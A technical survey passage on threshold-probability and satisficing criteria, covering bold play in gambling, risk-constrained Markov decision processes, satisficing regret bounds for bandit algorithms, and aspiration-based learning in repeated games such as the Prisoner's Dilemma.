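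An agent that is behind its target takes large risks when cautious play is unlikely to get it there. Suppose a gambler has 5 units, needs 10, and has a 0.4 chance of winning each even-money bet. She would not bet if she wanted to maximize her expected money, but to maximize her chance of reaching 10 she accepts a 60% chance of losing everything. Once she has 10, she has no reason to continue, since another bet can only put her success at risk.

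Bold play is one of many optimal strategies at unfavorable odds. A gambler with 6 units who wants 10 can stake 4, as bold play requires, or she can stake 1 and try to reach 10 while staying above 5, staking everything if she falls to 5. Both plans succeed with probability 0.465. Siegrist describes infinitely many optimal strategies of this kind, some of which involve many more bets than bold play. All of them stake everything when the gambler has exactly half the target.

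### From gambling to decision processes

*Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (White, 1993) extends the threshold criterion to discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. It derives the optimality equation, proves that a fixed decision rule can be optimal, and describes algorithms for finding one. One of these algorithms is value iteration, but the paper's error estimate for it is not in a form that a program can calculate. *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Toyonaga and Nakao, 2000) aims to provide a computable estimate. *Optimal threshold probability in undiscounted Markov decision processes with a target set* (Ohtsubo) proves results similar to White's for undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a target state.

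Ohtsubo and Toyonaga (2004), in *Equivalence classes for optimizing risk models in Markov decision processes*, sorted eight related problems of maximizing or minimizing such probabilities into two classes and showed how the solutions within each class are related. Earlier work, including White's paper and a 1999 paper by Wu and Lin, had dealt only with the first class.

Filar, Krass and Ross (1995), in *Percentile performance criteria for limiting average Markov decision processes*, asked whether a policy can bring the long-run average reward up to a target with a required probability. Here the agent doesn't have to track how much reward it still needs, because no finite sum affects the average over an endless run. Xu and Mannor explain that the problem reduces to the probability of entering certain groups of states that the agent then never leaves.

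Researchers arrived at the criterion independently several times. Xu and Mannor wrote that they knew of no earlier work on it for discounted problems or problems with a deadline, although White's paper had appeared 18 years before. In *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham trace it to a 1998 paper by Yu, Lin and Yan, in which the agent maximizes the probability that its total cost stays within a limit.

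Xu and Mannor also proved that the problem is NP-hard. Their proof turns the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-hard, into a threshold problem. The knapsack problem is to choose items worth at least V in total with a total weight of at most W. In the matching decision process, the agent considers the items one by one. If it takes an item of weight w, it earns the item's value but continues safely only with probability 1/2ʷ, and otherwise it suffers a huge loss. Taking items of weights 1 and 2, for instance, avoids the loss with probability ½ × ¼ = 1/2³, where 3 is the total weight. The agent can therefore reach V with probability at least 1/2ᵂ exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

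In practice, large or finely divided rewards make the problem difficult. For whole-number rewards, the larger table gives an exact answer in time polynomial in the number of steps, states and actions and the size of the largest reward. For other rewards, Xu and Mannor round them to a grid. The resulting policy is at least as likely to reach V as any policy is to reach V + ε, and the running time grows polynomially as ε shrinks.

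### Thresholds as constraints

A threshold criterion considers only whether the agent succeeds or fails. In *Optimizing expectation with guarantees in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Novotny and colleagues criticize earlier methods for this limitation in problems where the agent can't fully observe its state. Their own method doesn't rely on the expected payoff or the threshold alone.

In Xu and Mannor's chance-constrained variant, the agent maximizes its expected return subject to reaching the threshold with at least a given probability. Randomizing can help here. Of the three options from the beginning of the report, A pays 4 for sure, B pays 10 with probability 0.4, and C pays 20 with probability 0.3. If the agent must get at least 5 with probability at least 0.35, B is the only single option that qualifies, and it averages 4. Choosing between B and C with equal probability also meets the requirement,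 with a 0.35 chance of getting at least 5, and averages 5.

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, drop the maximization and look for a policy that meets any number of conditions of the form P(Gᵢ ≥ vᵢ) ≥ αᵢ at once. For example, a traveler might want to arrive within one time limit on at least half of trips and within a longer one on at least 95%, while keeping fuel consumption below a limit on at least half. These conditions bound the probabilities of events, so they are aspirations in the sense used earlier.

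As with the commuter described earlier, meeting all the conditions may require a coin toss. If one route scores well only on speed and another only on fuel, choosing between them by coin toss gives a good result on each measure half the time. Each journey is still good on only one measure, because the query constrains the probability of meeting each condition separately, not the probability of meeting them all at once.

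The difficulty of a query depends on the quantities involved. For nonnegative costs that add up until the agent reaches its destination, Randour and colleagues give an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the query. This suits typical problems, which have a large model and a short list of conditions. If several quantities can both rise and fall, no algorithm can answer every query. It is not known whether an algorithm can answer every query about discounted sums, so the paper gives an approximate method that answers correctly except when the thresholds lie within an arbitrarily small margin of the borderline.

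### Computing whole return distributions

An agent can learn the distribution of its return and then apply a criterion to that distribution, so each criterion doesn't need its own algorithm. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with a running total in the state, called the stock. The stock starts at −τ and rises with each reward, so in an undiscounted problem it is the negative of the amount still needed to reach τ.

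For every combination of state, stock and action, the agent stores the whole distribution of the remaining return. It then picks the action with the highest average of f(stock + remaining return), where f is a function that expresses the goal. With a target of 5, different functions lead to different choices among A, B and C:

| f(y), where y is return minus target | Goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|
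| y | Highest expected return | C |
| 1 if y > 0, otherwise 0 | Highest chance of exceeding the target | B |
| −\|y\| | Smallest average distance from the target | A |
| y if y < 0, otherwise 0 | Smallest average shortfall | A |

Minimizing the average distance from the target differs from aspiring to an expected return of exactly 5. An equal mix of A and C meets that aspiration exactly, but its individual results are off by 4.5 on average, whereas A is always off by 1. Minimizing the average distance therefore controls single runs, which a correct average doesn't. But the agent is again maximizing something, and it can't choose a safer action whose result is slightly further from the target.

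If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, the method provably maximizes the probability of exceeding a threshold. It can fail in endless discounted problems. Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait, and its goal is a return above 0. Even a heavily discounted reward is above 0, so at every step waiting looks as good as taking the reward, and an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never gets the reward. An agent that maximized its expected return would take the reward at once, since waiting makes it smaller. The proof for endless problems doesn't cover threshold objectives because it requires that a small change in the return cause only a small change in f, and here f jumps at the threshold.

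Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep learning version, DηN, and trained it to keep its return close to a stated value. In a small deterministic grid, a single trained agent's average return was within 0.15 of each of eight targets between −8 and 7. In the video game Pong, where the return is the discounted difference in points, its average was within 0.23 of the target for six targets from −4 to 2. For a target of 4 it averaged only 2.26, possibly because the training data contained too few returns that high. The researchers had cut the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds so that late points would have a meaningful effect on the discounted return.

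The ball in Pong moves the same way whatever score the agent is aiming for, so a recorded step is valid for any stock. The researchers relabeled each recorded sequence with randomly chosen stocks before training on it, and couldn't reproduce the Pong results without this step.

These experiments tested accuracy, not the probability of passing a threshold. In another test, the agent maximized the average amount by which it exceeded a very high target, so all results below the target counted the same. If the first risky move yielded no reward, the agent could no longer reach the target, so all actions had equal value and it acted at random. An agent that maximizes the probability of reaching a threshold also has no preference between actions once it can't succeed.

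### Uncertain targets and expected utility

So far the agent has known its threshold exactly. If the threshold is uncertain, maximizing the chance of beating it is the same as maximizing an expected utility, as Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) proved in *Expected Utility Without Utility*.

The proof takes one line. Let T be the target and X the payoff, and assume that they are independent. Then

P(X ≥ T) = Σᵧ P(X = y) P(T ≤ y) = Σᵧ P(X = y) U(y), where U(y) = P(T ≤ y)

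The right-hand side is the expected utility of X. Conversely, any bounded, increasing and suitably continuous utility function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it is then the cumulative distribution of some target.

The three options show how much this covers:

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 or 10, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20, equally likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

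In the last row, each probability is the option's mean divided by 20, so an agent with this very vague target makes the same choices as one that maximizes its expected return. When low targets are the most likely, extra payoff matters less as the payoff grows, so the agent avoids risk.

*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extends the result to Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choice when the probabilities are the decision maker's own judgments. If someone's choices satisfy these axioms, an observer can't tell from those choices whether the person is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. The paper recommends talking about targets because people find them easier to set and monitor, and it explicitly keeps the principle of optimizing.

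This translation also explains the gambler's behavior. If a target is uncertain but most likely close to what someone already has, the utility function is S-shaped. The person then seeks risk below the target and avoids it above, as people often do with losses and gains. With a known target of 10, the S becomes a step at 10. Ending with 9 units is then no better than ending with none, so the gambler is willing to lose everything.

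The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who needs a higher return when inflation is high. The same nominal return may meet the target when inflation is low and miss it when inflation is high, so no single utility function of the return describes the investor's choices. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) studies the general case, where expected utility is the special case with an independent target. A dependent target allows a wider range of preferences, but the investor still picks the option with the highest probability of meeting the target.

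### Maximal or sufficient probability

The equivalence supports the earlier conclusion that threshold-seeking is a form of maximization. When returns are bounded, even a plain return maximizer maximizes the chance of beating some uncertain target, so describing an agent as pursuing a target doesn't distinguish it from a return maximizer.

A known threshold leaves more ties between actions than a goal of earning as much as possible. An agent that has secured its target can choose freely among all actions that don't endanger it, and could use a secondary criterion to do so. The gambler with 6 units could use one to decide between staking 4 and staking 1. But a tie breaks if one action makes success even slightly more likely, and the agent then has to take that action, like the AI that wanted a pink car. Uncertainty about the target also breaks ties. If an agent has the 10 units it was told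 to get but thinks its user may have meant 12, it has a reason to collect two more whenever it can do so without risk.

An agent is no longer maximizing if it only needs the probability of reaching the threshold to be high enough. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) uses the term "robust satisficing" for a version of this idea in repeated choices. An option is good enough if its payoff is at least M with probability at least Π. If M is 5 and Π is 0.25, both B and C qualify. If Π is 0.35, only B does, so the agent has to find the option most likely to reach the threshold, just as a maximizer would.

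The gambler with 5 units could settle for a 10% chance of reaching 10 by staking everything with probability ¼ and otherwise keeping her money. She would then succeed with probability ¼ × 40% = 10% and lose everything with probability 15%, compared with 60% if she maximized her chance of reaching 10. As with other "at least" goals, requiring a chance of at least 10% would still let her maximize. If the state includes the running total and the number of bets is limited, an aspiration-based planner can aim for exactly 10%, or any other probability from 0 to 40%.

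## Good-enough exploration and satisficing regret in bandits

An agent often has to learn how good its options are by trying them, and it loses reward each time it tries a poor one. If it only needs an option that is good enough, it can search less. Satisficing bandit algorithms use a good-enough level of reward to reduce exploration in this way, but they don't stop the agent from collecting more than that level.

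In every round the agent plays the same bandit, whose K options pay random rewards with fixed means that the agent doesn't know.

### Two kinds of regret

Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the total amount by which the means of its choices fall short of the best mean, μ*. If aₜ is the choice in round t, the regret after T rounds is

Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)]

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, replace the best mean with a good-enough level τ and charge nothing for choices at or above it. Their satisficing regret is

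Σₜ max{τ − μ(aₜ), 0}

Suppose options X, Y and Z have means of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and the aspiration level is 0.5. In 100 rounds, an agent chooses X 20 times, Y 50 times and Z 30 times. Its ordinary regret is 20 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.2 = 20. Its satisficing regret is only 20 × 0.2 = 4, because Y is good enough. The agent's average reward is 0.6, which is above the level, but the surplus from Y and Z doesn't offset the shortfall from X. An agent that always chose Z would have no regret of either kind.

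Ordinary regret must keep growing. Lai and Robbins proved that any algorithm that does well whatever the means are must try each inferior option a number of times that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of T. A poor record for Y may be due to bad luck, and the algorithm can find out only by trying Y again. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum number of tries in the long run is 2/0.2² = 50 times the natural logarithm of T for Y and 8 times the logarithm for X. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds therefore adds about 115 tries of Y and 18 of X to these minimums. The added tries of X increase satisficing regret by about 3.7, so an agent that keeps looking for the best option also has unbounded satisficing regret.

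If the agent knows the level, it can compare each option with a fixed number instead of with other options whose means are also uncertain. Michel and colleagues' simplest algorithm, Simple-Sat, tries each option once. From then on, it plays the option with the highest observed mean if that mean reaches the level, and otherwise picks an option at random.

Three things can make Simple-Sat play X:

- It tries X once at the start, which costs 0.2.
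- X may look good enough by luck. The probability that X's observed mean is at least 0.5 after n tries is at most exp(−n × 0.2²/2). Added up over all n, these probabilities come to at most 2/0.2² = 50, so the agent makes this mistake at most 50 times on average, at a cost of 10.
- Z may look bad by luck, which can set off random choices. By the same calculation, with Z's margin of 0.3 above the level, the agent picks Z at random at most 2/0.3² ≈ 22 times on average. Random choice picks X equally often, which costs at most 22 × 0.2 ≈ 4.4.

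The expected satisficing regret is therefore at most about 14.6, even if the agent plays for ever. In general, with Δᵢ for option i's shortfall below the level and Δ* for the best option's margin above it, the bound is

Σᵢ (Δᵢ + 2/Δᵢ + 2Δᵢ/Δ*²)

where the sum runs over the options below the level. The proof assumes that extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution, which is always true of rewards in a fixed range, and that the best mean is strictly above the level. Michel and colleagues note that an adaptation of another algorithm gives a constant bound when the two are equal.

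The agent can't get the same result by testing the options for a while and then committing to one. If it has a 1% chance of committing to X, its expected satisficing regret grows by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per round, or 2,000 over a million rounds. Simple-Sat avoids this because it keeps checking the option it plays.

Michel and colleagues show that for any algorithm there are problems in which the satisficing regret is at least proportional to the sum of 1/Δᵢ. So in the worst case the agent still has to explore every option, but the amount of exploration doesn't depend on how long it plays. Nobody has shown whether the term with Δ* is necessary.

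### Satisfaction and sufficiency

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard had earlier distinguished satisfaction from sufficiency in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*. Satisfaction means choosing an option whose mean is at or above the aspiration level, and sufficiency means being confident enough that it is. The agent updates a probability that each option is satisfactory. If this probability is above 1 − δ for the option it chooses, the agent incurs no regret, even if the option's mean is below the level. With δ = 0, the agent must be certain, which is impossible in finite time.

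The algorithms are variants of UCL, which gives every option an optimistic value equal to its estimated mean plus a margin for uncertainty. Ordinary UCL plays the option with the highest value. The satisficing versions play any option whose value reaches the aspiration level, or the option with the highest value if none does.

With δ = 0, the margin for an untried option grows slowly over time, so even a poor option eventually qualifies again. The bound on the number of tries of each unsatisfactory option grows with the logarithm of T. With δ above 0, the margin depends on δ instead of time, and the bound is constant. For normally distributed rewards with a known standard deviation σ, and no prior information about the means, it is

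(4σ²/Δᵢ²) [Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/3)]² + 1

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For option X, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.15, the bound is about 272 tries. With δ = 0.03 it is about 542.

This constant bound is weaker than it looks. After that many tries of X, the proof shows only that the probability of choosing X again is at most δ in any round. A 15% chance of choosing X in every round would add 0.03 to the regret per round under Michel and colleagues' definition, but the sufficiency rule excludes mistakes that the agent makes with enough confidence.

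The same algorithms work for robust satisficing, in which an option must yield a reward of at least M with probability at least Π. The agent subtracts M from each reward, divides by the option's standard deviation, and uses Φ⁻¹(Π) as the level. If Π is 0.9, an option is good enough when its mean reward is at least 1.28 standard deviations above M.

Reverdy and colleagues also claimed that satisficing regret must grow logarithmically when δ = 0, which contradicts the constant bound for Simple-Sat. Michel and colleagues trace the mistake to a result borrowed from a problem where the agent plays several options at once and has to find all of the best ones. A satisficing agent needs only one option above the level, so the result doesn't apply.

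### SAT-UCB: a fallback for levels out of reach

If no option reaches the level, satisficing regret grows in every round whatever the agent does. With a level of 1, even Z costs 0.2 per round. Simple-Sat then handles the situation badly, because it keeps choosing at random most of the time. Michel and colleagues' main algorithm, SAT-UCB, turns into a maximizer instead. After trying each option once, it applies these rules in order:

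1. If any option's observed mean reaches the level, play one of those options.
2. Otherwise, if any option's upper confidence bound reaches the level, pick one of those at random.
3. Otherwise, play the option with the highest upper confidence bound.

The upper confidence bound is the observed mean plus √[2 log(1 + t log²t)/n], where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option and t is the round number. The third rule is UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm.

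If the best mean is above the level, SAT-UCB's bound on satisficing regret is the same as Simple-Sat's, except that the last term is 7Δᵢ/Δ*² instead of 2Δᵢ/Δ*². For X, Y and Z with a level of 0.5, the bound is about 25.8. If the best mean is at or below the level, SAT-UCB's ordinary regret grows in the long run no faster than the logarithm of T times the sum of 2/(μ* − μᵢ) over the inferior options. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, this equals Lai and Robbins's minimum, so an unrealistic level does not make regret grow faster in the long run.

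The bounds hold no matter how the agent chooses among the options in the first rule. A designer could therefore use a secondary criterion, as in the SatisfIA planning algorithm, and pick the safest option whose observed mean is high enough. Michel and colleagues instead choose for performance, and their best version picks the option whose confidence interval lies most clearly above the level.

The experiments used 20 options with mean rewards from 0 to 0.95 and a level of 0.8, which four options met. Averaged over 100 runs, SAT-UCB's satisficing regret leveled off, while that of UCB1 and the other established algorithms kept growing. Ordinary UCL accumulated less satisficing regret than the version that Reverdy and colleagues designed for satisfaction. SAT-UCB+, which leaves out the random exploration in the second rule, performed best, but nobody has proved a constant bound for it. When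 the level was 1, which no option met, SAT-UCB did slightly worse than UCB1 at first because of its random exploration, but later caught up.

### When options lie just below the level

These bounds become useless if some options fall just short of good enough. Ruling out an option that falls short by 0.1 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries and adds about 10 to the regret. For a shortfall of 0.01, it takes about 10,000 tries and adds about 100. If the options form a continuous range, such as all possible prices for a product, the shortfall can be arbitrarily small.

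Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, solved this problem with an algorithm called SELECT, which they later presented at the ICLR 2025 conference. Instead of eliminating bad options one by one, it looks for a single candidate and tests it. It needs an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time. For a finite set of options, round i of the search goes like this:

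1. Run the ordinary algorithm for 4ⁱ steps and draw one of those steps at random. The option played in that step becomes the candidate.
2. Play the candidate another 4ⁱ times.
3. Calculate the candidate's lower confidence bound, its observed mean over its n test plays minus √(4 log n/n). Keep playing it as long as this bound is at or above the level. When it falls below, start the next round.

An ordinary low-regret algorithm mostly plays good options, so a random draw from its choices is likely to be good. The test is deliberately strict. A bad candidate fails after one extra step on average, even if its mean is just below the level. Without the plays in step 2, a good candidate would also fail. If its mean is 0.3 above the level, the margin √(4 log n/n) drops below 0.3 only after about 245 plays. The first three rounds provide 4, 16 and 64 plays, so the candidate will probably fail then,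 and its chances improve from the fourth round on.

The expected satisficing regret stays bounded because late rounds are rare. Each round can add about twice as much regret as the previous one, ignoring logarithmic factors. But once the rounds are long enough, each has at most a 1/4 chance of ending and leading to another. Each further round therefore adds at most about half as much expected regret as the one before, so the total is finite.

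For K options, the bound is proportional to K/Δ*, apart from logarithmic factors, so it doesn't depend on how close the bad options are to the level. Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and grows without limit as Δ* approaches zero. However small Δ* is, though, the satisficing regret exceeds the ordinary algorithm's regret bound by at most logarithmic factors. The same holds for SELECT's ordinary regret when no option reaches the level.

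An algorithm with low average regret can still have occasional runs with very high regret. An extended version of the paper adds SELECT-LITE, which makes such runs much rarer and keeps the expected satisficing regret constant. This combination is impossible for ordinary regret, since any algorithm whose expected regret grows only logarithmically must have a substantial risk of very bad runs. The extended version also tests SELECT on a pricing problem built from avocado sales data, where it beat the other algorithms whether or not the level was achievable.

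### Settling early when time matters

With enough options, an agent may never find the best one. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider K options with unknown rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single try reveals an option's reward exactly. After t tries, the agent has found the best option with probability at most t/K. But it needs only 1/ε tries on average to find one within ε of the maximum possible reward of 1, however many options there are.

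Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, plays each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. If the number of options K is infinite, some untried option is always better than those already tried, so the algorithm tries a new one in every round and never goes back. Its average reward stays at ½. Satisficing Thompson sampling instead plays each option with the probability that it is the satisficing option, defined here as the first one with a reward of at least 1 − ε. It therefore tries options in order and stays with the first that is good enough.

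Suppose the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round. Thompson sampling loses ½ per round on average, for a total discounted regret of 1/[2(1 − γ)]. The satisficing agent loses about ½ in each of roughly 1/ε rounds of searching, and then ε/2 per round on average, because the reward it settles for lies somewhere between 1 − ε and 1. Its total is at most about

1/(2ε) + ε/[2(1 − γ)]

This is smallest at ε = √(1 − γ), where it equals 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the agent should accept any reward of at least 0.9, and its regret is at most 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. With γ = 0.9999, its regret is at most 100, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling.

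The discounted regret in this comparison is measured against the best option, so the good-enough level is a means of earning more. Russo and Van Roy also define a satisficing regret, which compares each reward with the best mean minus a tolerance D. Unlike in Michel and colleagues' version, a surplus in one round can offset a shortfall in another. The level is also set relative to the best mean instead of being fixed in advance, so it is always reachable.

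Their general bound on this regret is

√[Γ × I / (1 − γ²)]

Here, I is the amount of information the agent needs to identify the satisficing option, and Γ is the squared loss of reward per unit of information gained. The bound assumes that the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds and that the satisficing option is within D of the best on average. In the example with noiseless rewards, finding the best of a million options takes about 20 bits of information, but finding the first one within 0.1 of the maximum takes only about 4.7 bits, even with infinitely many options.

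This suggests defining "good enough" by information. The agent can aim for the rule that requires the least information among all those that pick an option within D of the best on average. The same problem arises in the theory of lossy compression, where the goal is to describe a picture, for example, in as few bits as possible with an acceptable loss of quality. For rewards that depend linearly on p unknown, normally distributed quantities, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the required information implies that halving D adds at most p bits.

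Arumugam and Van Roy extended this idea to decision processes. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* describes their agent as learning a simplified model of the world, just detailed enough to yield a satisfactory policy. Whether a policy is satisfactory depends on the information currently available, not on a fixed level of reward. The algorithm generalizes Thompson sampling for decision processes and guarantees a bound on ordinary regret, averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible.

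### The Risk-sensitive Satisficing rule

A much simpler rule comes from research on human and animal choice. Animals that expect to find less food than they need tend to prefer variable food sources, while those that expect enough tend to prefer reliable ones. The Risk-sensitive Satisficing rule reproduces this switch by playing the option with the highest value of

(share of trials) × (observed mean − level)

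Suppose the agent has tried a common option 90 times, with a mean of 0.5, and a rare option 10 times, with a mean of 0.4:

| Level | Common option | Rare option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 | 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 | Rare |
| 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × (−0.05) = −0.005 | Common |

When both options fall short of the level, a small share of trials shrinks an option's penalty, so the agent explores. When an option exceeds the level, a large share of trials increases its value, so the agent keeps choosing the familiar one. It may do this even if another option looks much better. If the rare option's mean were 0.8, its value at a level of 0.45 would be only 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, and the agent would still choose the common option.

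Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved in 2019 that this rule has finite ordinary regret if the level lies between the best mean and the second-best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) explains why this condition matters. Multiplying every value by the total number of trials doesn't change which is highest, and it turns each value into the sum of reward minus level over that option's trials. On average, playing the best option then raises its value, while playing any other option lowers that option's value, so the agent eventually abandons the inferior ones. This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, because the agent must be given a level that separates the best option from the rest, which is information an ordinary bandit algorithm lacks.

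The paper's main contribution is a new interpretation of the rule. Adding the level to every value also leaves the ranking unchanged, and it gives

(1 − share) × level + share × observed mean

The agent thus acts as if it initially expected every option to be exactly good enough and weighted each option's record by its share of trials. In the example with a level of 0.6, the estimates are 0.51 for the common option and 0.58 for the rare one. This resembles Bayesian updating with the level as the prior mean, except that an option's prior becomes stronger whenever the agent plays a different option.

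As a result, the estimate for an abandoned option drifts back toward the level, although the agent has forgotten nothing. In one simulation, the agent alternated between options with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for 100 rounds, then followed the rule with a level of 0.6. If the poorer option succeeds in 10 of its 50 trials and the agent doesn't return to it, its estimate rises from 0.4 at round 100 to 0.58 at round 1,000. Shinriki and colleagues suggest testing for this in animals by changing how much food the animals need and then seeing how they value abandoned options.

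If the level is unreachable, the rule never settles on one option. With true means of 0.5 and 0.4 and a level of 0.6, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.2, and the agent ends up playing the better option about twice as often as the other. It therefore chooses the worse option in about a third of rounds forever, and its ordinary regret grows by about 0.033 per round.

Simulations with eight options and random success probabilities showed the same problem. The rule had lower ordinary regret than SAT-UCB+, averaged over 1,000 runs, when the level was halfway between the two best means, but its regret grew in proportion to time when the level was 1.

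Shinriki and colleagues address this by lowering the level as evidence accumulates that the other options are worse than the apparent best. With the observed means of 0.5 and 0.4 and an original level of 1, their formula gives a level of about 0.95 after 10 trials of the poorer option, and about 0.52 after 100 trials if the means stay the same. The adjusted rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ in the simulations with both levels, but the finite-regret theorem doesn't cover it. The group has also extended the original rule to deep reinforcement learning.

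### From single options to whole policies

A decision process has far too many policies for the agent to treat each one as a separate bandit option. Ten states and four actions already give 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner instead have the agent learn one model of the world that it can use for all policies. A policy is good enough if its long-run average reward per step is above the required level.

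Their algorithm SAT-RL first collects several samples of every action in every state. It then repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the best policy in the estimated model.
2. If this policy's average reward in the model reaches the level, follow it until the agent has visited all the states that the policy keeps returning to. Otherwise, collect more samples of every action in every state.

When it isn't exploring, SAT-RL thus always follows the best policy it can find in its model. The level only determines when the agent should improve the model. Such an agent explores less than an ordinary learner, but it is no more moderate in how it uses what it knows.

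If the best policy's average is above the level, the expected satisficing regret stays below a constant. With n states and m actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that is usually negligible, the constant is

mn²D^3.5/Δ*² + Δmax mn²W³/Δmin²

The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. W is the longest finite average travel time under any fixed policy. Δ* is the best policy's margin above the level, and Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest shortfalls of policies below it. The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1 and a world where the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake.

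This constant can be very large. Doubling the diameter multiplies the first term by about 11, and some policy may fall just short of the level, which makes Δmin tiny. The only lower bound is proportional to mn/Δmin, and Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think that some of the gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from their method of proof.

A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, also handles levels that may be out of reach. It explores with UCRL2, an established algorithm that maximizes reward. The guarantees depend on the level:

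| Level | Satisficing regret | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|
| Between the best and second-best averages | Constant | Constant |
| At or below the second-best average | Constant | Can grow in proportion to time |
| Equal to the best average | No constant bound proved | Similar to UCRL2 |
| Above the best average | Grows in proportion to time | Similar to UCRL2 |

Without further assumptions, UCRL2's regret grows roughly with the square root of time. It grows only logarithmically if there is a clear gap between the best and second-best policies.

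The second row of the table involves an unavoidable trade-off, which X, Y and Z already show at a level of 0.5. An agent that settles on Y has constant satisficing regret, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.2 in every round. An algorithm that reliably finds the best option in every problem has to keep trying all the others from time to time, including X, and each try of X adds 0.2 to its satisficing regret. The satisficing agent explores less but is not guaranteed to find Z, although it can keep Z if it finds it first.

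## Aspiration-based learning in repeated games

In a bandit problem, the agent's behavior doesn't change the options' mean payoffs, but in a repeated game, payoffs also depend on another player, who may be learning too. If both players look for the action with the highest payoff, both can end up worse off. In several models from economics and computer science, players who only check whether their last payoff was good enough get higher payoffs than players who try to maximize them.

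### Win-stay, lose-shift

In these models, a player repeats an action if its payoff was at least the player's aspiration, and otherwise becomes more likely to switch. If a dissatisfied player always switches, game theorists call the rule win-stay, lose-shift.

The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their payoff for the round both defect and get 1 each.

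If both players follow win-stay, lose-shift with the same fixed aspiration, the result depends on where it lies:

| Aspiration | After joint cooperation | After joint defection | After one player defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cooperation continues | Defection continues | Both defect from then on |
| 2 | Cooperation continues | Both cooperate from then on | Both defect once, then cooperate |
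| 3.5 | Both defect next | Both cooperate next | Both defect, then alternate |

With an aspiration of 2, a lone cooperator gets 0 and switches, while the defector gets 4 and stays. Both then defect and get 1, so both switch to cooperation. Play reaches mutual cooperation within two rounds from any start. With an aspiration of 0.5, a payoff of 1 is enough, so mutual defection persists. With an aspiration of 3.5, even the payoff from mutual cooperation falls short, so the players alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection and average 2 per round.

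Two players with different aspirations may not learn to cooperate either. Suppose Ann's aspiration is 2, Bob's is 0.5, and both start by defecting. Bob is always satisfied and keeps defecting. Ann is never satisfied, so she alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5. Bob averages 2.5, although he would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Aspirations that follow experience

A player can adjust an aspiration α after each payoff r:

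α ← λα + (1 − λ)r

The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration moves. With λ = 0.9, two players who start by cooperating with aspirations of 3.5 alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection for four rounds. By then their aspirations have fallen to about 2.97, so the next joint cooperation satisfies both and they keep cooperating. But if both start by defecting with aspirations of 0.5, which is too low, their aspirations rise toward 1 and never pass it, so they keep defecting.

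Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) added occasional random shocks to the aspirations. Suppose Ann and Bob both defect with aspirations of 1, and a shock raises Ann's to 1.2. She tries cooperating and gets 0, while Bob gets 4, which raises his aspiration to 1.3. Ann goes back to defecting. Both now get 1, which is below both their aspirations, so both switch to cooperation and stay there. Mutual cooperation recovers from a similar shock. If both players cooperate with aspirations of 3 and a shock raises Ann's to 3.2, they return to lasting cooperation six rounds later.

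In the model that Ray and colleagues analyzed, the probability that a player switches actions depends on how far the payoff falls short of the player's aspiration. They proved that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough. The result covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and some games of coordination and common interest.

Slow adjustment gives the players time to find cooperation. While both aspirations are between 1 and 3, only mutual cooperation satisfies both players. Payoffs range from 0 to 4, so an update can move an aspiration by at most 4(1 − λ). Moving it by 1 takes at least 25 rounds with λ = 0.99 and 250 with λ = 0.999.

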